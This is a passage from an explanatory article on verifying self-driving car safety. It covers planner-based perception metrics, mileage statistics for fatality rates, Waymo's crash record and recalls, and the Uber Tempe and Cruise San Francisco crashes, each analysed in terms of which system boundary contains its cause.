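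This is consistent with the refinement rule, which only keeps an existing proof valid. There was no proof here, and the car had made the right decision only because two errors cancelled out. A contract for the position estimate would have exposed the problem before anyone improved the detector.

The detectors had no extra training on driving images, and estimating position from a single camera is difficult, so a commercial system might do better. The study also evaluates decisions one at a time. A moment of needless braking might have little effect on a journey, or it might cause a rear-end collision.

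### Weighting errors by their effect on the planner

Ordinary detection scores penalise a false obstacle 30 m behind the car about as much as one directly in front of it. A perception team could instead use a score that gives more weight to errors that affect driving. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposed one such score, PKL, which uses a planner to distinguish those errors from less important ones.

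The planner is a neural network that predicts where the car will be at several moments over the next four seconds. It makes one prediction from the objects that are really there and another from the objects that the detector reports. For each moment, call the resulting probabilities P and Q. The difference between them is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum covers every position x on a grid around the car. PKL adds up these differences over time. It is zero for a perfect detector and grows as the detector's errors change the plan.

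As a simplified example with only two outcomes, suppose the planner gives a 90% chance of stopping when it receives the correct objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead and the chance falls to 10%, the difference is 1.76. If the detector misses a distant parked car and the chance falls to 88%, the difference is 0.002. An ordinary score could count each as one missed object.

Philion and colleagues asked people to judge scenes in which PKL disagreed with standard scores, and people sided with PKL 79% of the time. But PKL can only be as good as its planner. If the planner ignores cyclists, PKL does not penalize a detector for missing them. The calculation also assumes that other road users do not react to the car during the four seconds. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores from such metrics are comparable only when they come from the same planner, so a carmaker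 cannot directly compare figures from two suppliers that use different planners.

PKL also has no physical unit, so a verifier who knows that a detector scores 0.5 still cannot calculate where the car will stop. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this criticism and instead rates each error by how much effort it makes the car put into avoiding a collision.

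Other researchers use scores that account for which direction of error is safer. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes one that checks whether the detected box fully covers the real object as seen from the car. Combined with the standard nuScenes detection score, this measure correlates strongly with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. The direction of error also matters for the emergency brake, where reporting an obstacle as closer than it is cannot violate Φ, but reporting it as farther away can.

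Ordinary scores can still be useful. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and averaged the results over 36 routes. The standard nuScenes score correlated with the driving score at 0.85. A perception team choosing between detectors for an otherwise unchanged car may therefore not need a planner-based metric.

A detector can score well on average and still make the one error that causes a crash. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches a junction and its detector misses a vehicle coming from the left, which leads to a collision. Throughout the approach, the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects.

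When engineers have a model of the controller and the brakes, they can calculate directly which errors matter, as in the taxiing and emergency-braking examples. A planner-based score is more useful when the planner is a network that nobody can describe with a formula. The score can help a team decide which errors to fix first, but it can't prove that the car will stop in time.

### How many miles without a death?

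Driving on public roads tests the widest boundary, with all the components, the maps, the remote staff and other road users working together. But fatal crashes are so rare that measuring how often they happen requires driving an enormous distance.

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about

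3/n.

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. An automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. The comparison is approximate because the calculation counts fatal crashes, some of which kill more than one person.

Even a much safer fleet would probably fail this test. If its true rate of fatal crashes were half that of human drivers, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without one. After one fatal crash, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

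### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in the calculation. Its main comparison combines crashes that caused deaths with those that caused serious injuries. The published percentages imply 3 such crashes for Waymo, compared with 58 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

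This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer serious crashes. Even the 95% upper limit for three observed crashes is about eight, far below 58. The evidence is much weaker for deaths alone. The upper limit would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles if none of the three crashes was fatal, about the same as the national rate in 2013, and 2.9 if all three were. The count of three could be slightly too low, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

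The comparison also depends on how Waymo calculates the human crash rate. It uses crashes on non-freeway streets in the same cities and adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injuries of any severity, it also assumes that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' crashes, and reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably makes that comparison less favourable to its cars.

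An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's own data come only from urban roads that had already been mapped. Those results therefore do not apply directly to country roads or to a city that Waymo has not mapped.

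The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark, and 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up nearly half of its injury crashes. The published totals include crashes regardless of fault and do not separate those where the Waymo car was hit from those where it hit another vehicle. Sudden braking by the Waymo car could have contributed to some of the rear-end crashes, so a developer should examine them before treating needless braking as harmless.

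### Last month's software

The 271 million miles come from every software version that Waymo has used on driverless rides. They show how safe the service has been on average, but a version released last month accounts for only a small part of them. Quartz reports a total of more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so the fleet drove at most about 17 million miles a month in the following quarter. Even if every car used the new version for the whole month, it would cover only about that distance, and the table shows how many crashes to expect over it.

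| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Expected at Waymo's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 64 | 11 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 27 | 5 |
| Serious injury or death | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Death, at the 2013 national rate | 0.2 | Not calculated |

A month would be enough to detect a doubling of the injury crash rate in the new version, since 23 crashes instead of 11 would be hard to explain by chance. A 25% increase, to about 14 crashes, could easily go unnoticed. A month without a death would show almost nothing about the death rate, because its upper limit would still be about 16 times the 2013 national rate.

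Miles driven with the older version are still relevant if the developer can show that the new version is no worse in any way that matters. To show this, the developer must record what changed and which contracts still hold, then run closed-loop tests of everything the change could affect. Component tests are probably more informative after a small change than after a large one. Wang and colleagues at Bosch cite research by Waymo in which open-loop errors predicted closed-loop failures within one family of network designs, but not across different designs. Vin and colleagues found in simulation that combining evidence about components can also reduce the number of whole-car tests. This works only if the assumptions about each component remain true.

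Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and says it uses its safety case to judge whether the cars are ready to drive. For a new version, the safety case has to come first, because crash data become available only after passengers have ridden in the cars. Waymo can then check the safety case against the data. If the safety case predicts 11 injury crashes and 23 occur, at least one of its assumptions is probably wrong, even if every component passed its test.

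## Crashes and recalls in which the cause crossed a boundary

When a car crashes even though its components passed their tests, investigators have to find which assumption was wrong. In several cases involving driverless and test cars, one part worked as its designers intended, but another part relied on it for something it did not provide. To find such a failure in advance, a verifier would have had to examine what lies inside the narrowest boundary that contains its whole cause.

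### Tempe, 2018: a tracker that lost its history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and had street lighting, and an operator sat in the driver's seat while the automated driving system (ADS) controlled the car.

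The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The car was traveling at about 40 mph and was roughly 100 m away, far enough to stop without braking hard. But the system kept changing its classification of her, and each change reset the tracker, according to the newsletter article *Blind Spot*. Without her earlier positions, the software could not calculate that she was moving into the car's path. It also did not predict that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk.

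At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the system planned to swerve around the woman as if she were standing still. Moments later it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these features behaved erratically. The system waited a second instead of braking hard. Then, 0.2 seconds before the impact, it alerted the operator, who had been watching a video, to a gentle slowdown.

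That second increased the impact speed. If the car had requested full braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, with the 0.2-second lag and 6 m/s² deceleration from the emergency-braking example, it would have hit her at about 10 m/s instead of about 17 m/s.

The detector would have met a specification that required it only to report an obstacle 100 m ahead. But the tracker needed a consistent class for each object, which the detector did not provide. Hekmatnejad and colleagues have a rule that an object must receive a class within a second and keep it, which would have flagged this behaviour in a recording.

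The decision to suppress emergency braking relied on a different assumption, that the operator, the only backup, would watch the road and brake. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking because it was not compatible with the ADS. Fortune (2019) adds that less than five months earlier Uber had cut its operators from two per car to one, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

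To contain the whole cause of the crash, the boundary must include the operator and the managers who decided how operators worked. A remedy could be limited to the software. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. With that software, the car would not have needed an attentive operator that night, although it might have on another.

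### San Francisco, 2023: a response to a different collision

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 m), as Fortune (2024) describes. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Before the first collision, the taxi had correctly tracked the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The system then failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about the taxi's position, according to Carrier Management (2024). It classified the event as a side impact and started to move out of traffic.

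Pulling over is reasonable after another car has scraped the side of a taxi, and the code that steers to the kerb may have had no fault. It relied on the collision type being correct and on nobody being under the taxi. A safer contract would let the taxi move only with evidence that the space it will pass over is clear. If no sensor covers the space underneath, the taxi cannot get that evidence after hitting what may be a person, so it has to wait until somebody checks.

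In its recall of 950 vehicles, which NHTSA quotes, Cruise blamed the "Collision Detection Subsystem" and stated that an updated car would have remained stationary. The narrowest boundary that contains the cause of the dragging is therefore the ADS, including the sensors and software that interpret a collision.

The property Φ from the emergency-braking example would have missed this failure even with the right boundary, because Φ ends at the time T when the car stops, and the dragging began after T. A specification for a driverless car has to continue until the car may safely drive on or a person has taken charge of it. The tracking rules need a similar extension, because Hekmatnejad and colleagues allow an object to vanish near the edge of the image, and a person who vanishes just in front of the bumper may be under the car.

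In a later collision, the decision to move the car passed to a remote worker. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in its lane. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

The system boundary must be wider to include Cruise's dealings with regulators. The company initially did not tell some of them that the taxi had dragged the woman. Cruise acknowledges that this was part of the reason California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The omission did not cause her injuries, but regulators cannot keep similar cars off the road pending a fix if they don't know about the failure.

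### School buses and an update to something else

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. From September 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early.

Waymo explains the cause of the recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the older feature then made the car move.

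The older feature responded as intended to the information it received, but it had relied on the old prediction method not producing this false result while a bus was loading children. The new method did produce it, so it did not refine the old one, although it may well have been more accurate on average. Waymo does not specify which of the two parts are learned, and a hand-written predictor could have caused the same failure.

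The narrowest boundary contains prediction and planning, tested together in closed loop with a stopped school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem.

The remedy prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025, but Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update. NHTSA is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

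At least one later incident involved a different interface, the one between the car and its remote staff. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash occurred, and five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

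Here the car stopped, requested help and followed the advice, so the ADS may have met its specification at every step. The assumption that the advice would be right was false. A boundary around the vehicle excludes the remote worker, and ranking one driving rule above another would not correct a wrong answer. The narrowest boundary that contains the known sequence of events includes the remote staff, the picture they receive and the wording of the question.

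The car itself could also keep waiting after a "No" for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm, because waiting would add only a few seconds to the trip, while driving on could kill a child. Asking a second worker would probably help less, because both would judge the same picture and could make the same mistake.

*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, mentions the Austin school district's request that the cars stop operating when children usually board and leave buses. This would have narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) instead of repairing a component. It would have prevented most encounters with loading buses, whether a bad prediction or a bad answer was to blame.

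### When every car needs help at once

A contract with remote staff has to state how quickly they answer as well as how often they are right. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and some answers came late.

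This can happen suddenly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 cars share a team that can answer 100 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a request every 20 minutes, so the team receives 50 a minute and answers promptly. During a power cut each car can drive for only 4 minutes before it needs to send another. The team can serve each car at most once every 10 minutes, so a car drives for 4 minutes and waits for 6. If the waiting cars block junctions, other cars may need help as well.

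Testing one car would not reveal the problem. The car can meet its specification and every worker can answer correctly, but the assumption that an answer arrives within a few seconds fails because all the cars share the same staff. Two programs that each need 60% of one processor conflict in the same way. The narrowest boundary that contains the conflict includes the whole fleet in a city and its remote staff. The power supply can stay outside, as long as the verifier assumes that power will sometimes fail everywhere at once.

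### Floods and closed freeways

Some failures began after perception had worked correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The car should have stopped. The whole cause was within the ADS, but the car would have passed a test of flood detection alone.

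Waymo's first remedy, however, was outside the ADS. On the same day, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The operator then had to guarantee that the cars would not meet deep water on those roads, so the cars no longer had to guarantee that they would stop for it.

Freeway construction was harder to handle. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in six separate events. Road authorities had planned these closures, so the cars could have received notice of them before setting out. A boundary around the ADS includes the failure to recognise the signs, but the lack of advance notice falls within a wider boundary that includes closure notices and maps.

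Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

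The second cause arises when two sensible rules conflict. One rule may require the car to move away from a hazard, while another forbids it to enter the only free lane. If the contract guarantees both rules but doesn't rank them, the planner has no basis for choosing between them, so engineers have to specify which comes first. Waymo's June update changed the ranking of the rules, improved recognition and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Its cars returned to freeways on 25 June.

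The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026), three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

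California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It also recalled 4,488 cars, and at the end of November it was still working on a lasting remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents and described the circumstances as unusual, which is too little information to locate the cause. The incidents show, however, that the June remedy did not cover every way a car could end up in a closed lane.

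A second recall filed on the same day concerned hand signals at junctions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. The false assumption was probably that an instruction lapses when the person who gave it is out of sight. Perception could correctly report that no officer was visible, so the narrowest boundary has to include the part of the ADS that remembers instructions and acts on them.

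### What each update changes

Waymo can change its cars' software, maps and permitted roads without bringing a car into a workshop. Each change can alter the system under verification or the assumptions about its environment, so engineers need to specify which software version, map version and permitted conditions a safety argument covers. The table lists changes from these cases and the contracts engineers should recheck.

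| Change | What it alters | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New method for predicting other road users, August 2025 | What prediction guarantees | Every rule that uses a prediction, including rules that nobody has edited |
| Restrictions on roads likely to flood, April 2026 | What the operator guarantees about the road | How soon a restriction reaches a car, and what a car does if it is already on such a road |
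| Better information on planned closures, June 2026 | What the car knows before it arrives | How old and complete the information is, and what the car does when it conflicts with signs or cones |
| More remote assistance in construction zones, June 2026 | What the car relies on staff to do | Response times, error rates and the workload when many cars ask at once |
| Expansion to freeways, 2025 | The range of speeds | Every distance that engineers calculated for lower speeds |

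The item in the last row can invalidate a proof even if the code doesn't change. At 65 mph (29 m/s), the formula for the camera-only emergency brake gives a trigger distance of about 87 m, compared with 45.3 m at 20 m/s. The network's accuracy in that example is guaranteed only within 50 m.

Engineers can limit the work by first checking whether the new component's contract refines the old one. If it does not, they have to trace the component's outputs to every part that uses them. As the school bus failure shows, this check covers only properties that someone has written down. The developer also needs a library of closed-loop tests, including situations with no obvious connection to the update.

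An update that narrows the ODD also needs checking, because making one assumption safer can send more cars into situations covered by another. For example, if a new map removes a freeway in a construction area, the cars take city streets instead, perhaps past a school when children are boarding buses.

### How much of the organisation belongs inside?

*From Silos to Systems* adapts MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method to AI. Leveson argues that safety emerges from the interaction of a system's parts, so nobody can establish that a system is safe by examining its parts one at a time. She counts managers and regulators as parts, along with machines, because they set the limits within which everyone else works. She therefore treats an accident as a failure of control somewhere in this larger system, even if no component broke.

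Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December 2025 recall did not fully solve the school bus problem. Koopman, the main author of UL 4600 (the safety standard with the widest scope), holds that a company's safety culture and incident response help make its cars safe or unsafe.

The Tempe crash strongly supports this view. A proof about Uber's software could have assumed an attentive operator and still been valid. Someone had to ask whether one person could stay attentive for hours in a car that usually drove itself, but Uber had no formal safety plan requiring anyone to ask. The Waymo cases support the argument differently, because a company has to judge whether its own remedy has worked before it returns its cars to service.

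The opposing argument is that if the boundary includes everything, nothing about the system can be verified. A safety culture is even harder to model than the behaviour of remote staff, and no model can predict what a manager will do under pressure. After any crash, someone can say that the company should have been more careful. The verifier also needs interfaces between the parts, so as to specify what each part must do for the others. If the operator, the regulator and the road authority all belong to one system, it may be true that "the system failed to prevent the crash", but that statement does not assign a duty to anybody.

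This objection is right about proofs, but it does not justify leaving the organisation out of the safety argument. Some of the organisation's duties are as measurable as a braking distance. For example, we can measure the time from the first dangerous event until the fleet can no longer repeat it. In the school bus case, the first known event was on 22 September 2025 and the update was finished on 17 November, 56 days later, according to Waymo's recall report. NHTSA says the fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so it covered around 16 million miles in that time. After the flood, Waymo restricted its cars on the same day.

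A failure that occurs once in a million miles would happen about 16 times in those 56 days, but most likely not at all in a single day. An operator could therefore commit to restricting the ODD within a day of recognising a dangerous pattern, and take longer to fix the software. A regulator could test that commitment with an unannounced drill. It could also test remote staff by inserting recorded scenes with known answers among the real requests and counting the mistakes and delays.

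Such duties belong in contracts between the organisation and the car, while the boundary for the proof about braking stays narrower. Such contracts would not have covered everything that went wrong at Uber or Cruise. A drill can measure how fast a company reacts to a known danger, but not whether its staff will report an embarrassing one. Regulators still depend on inspections, penalties for concealment and people inside the company willing to speak to bring those dangers to light.
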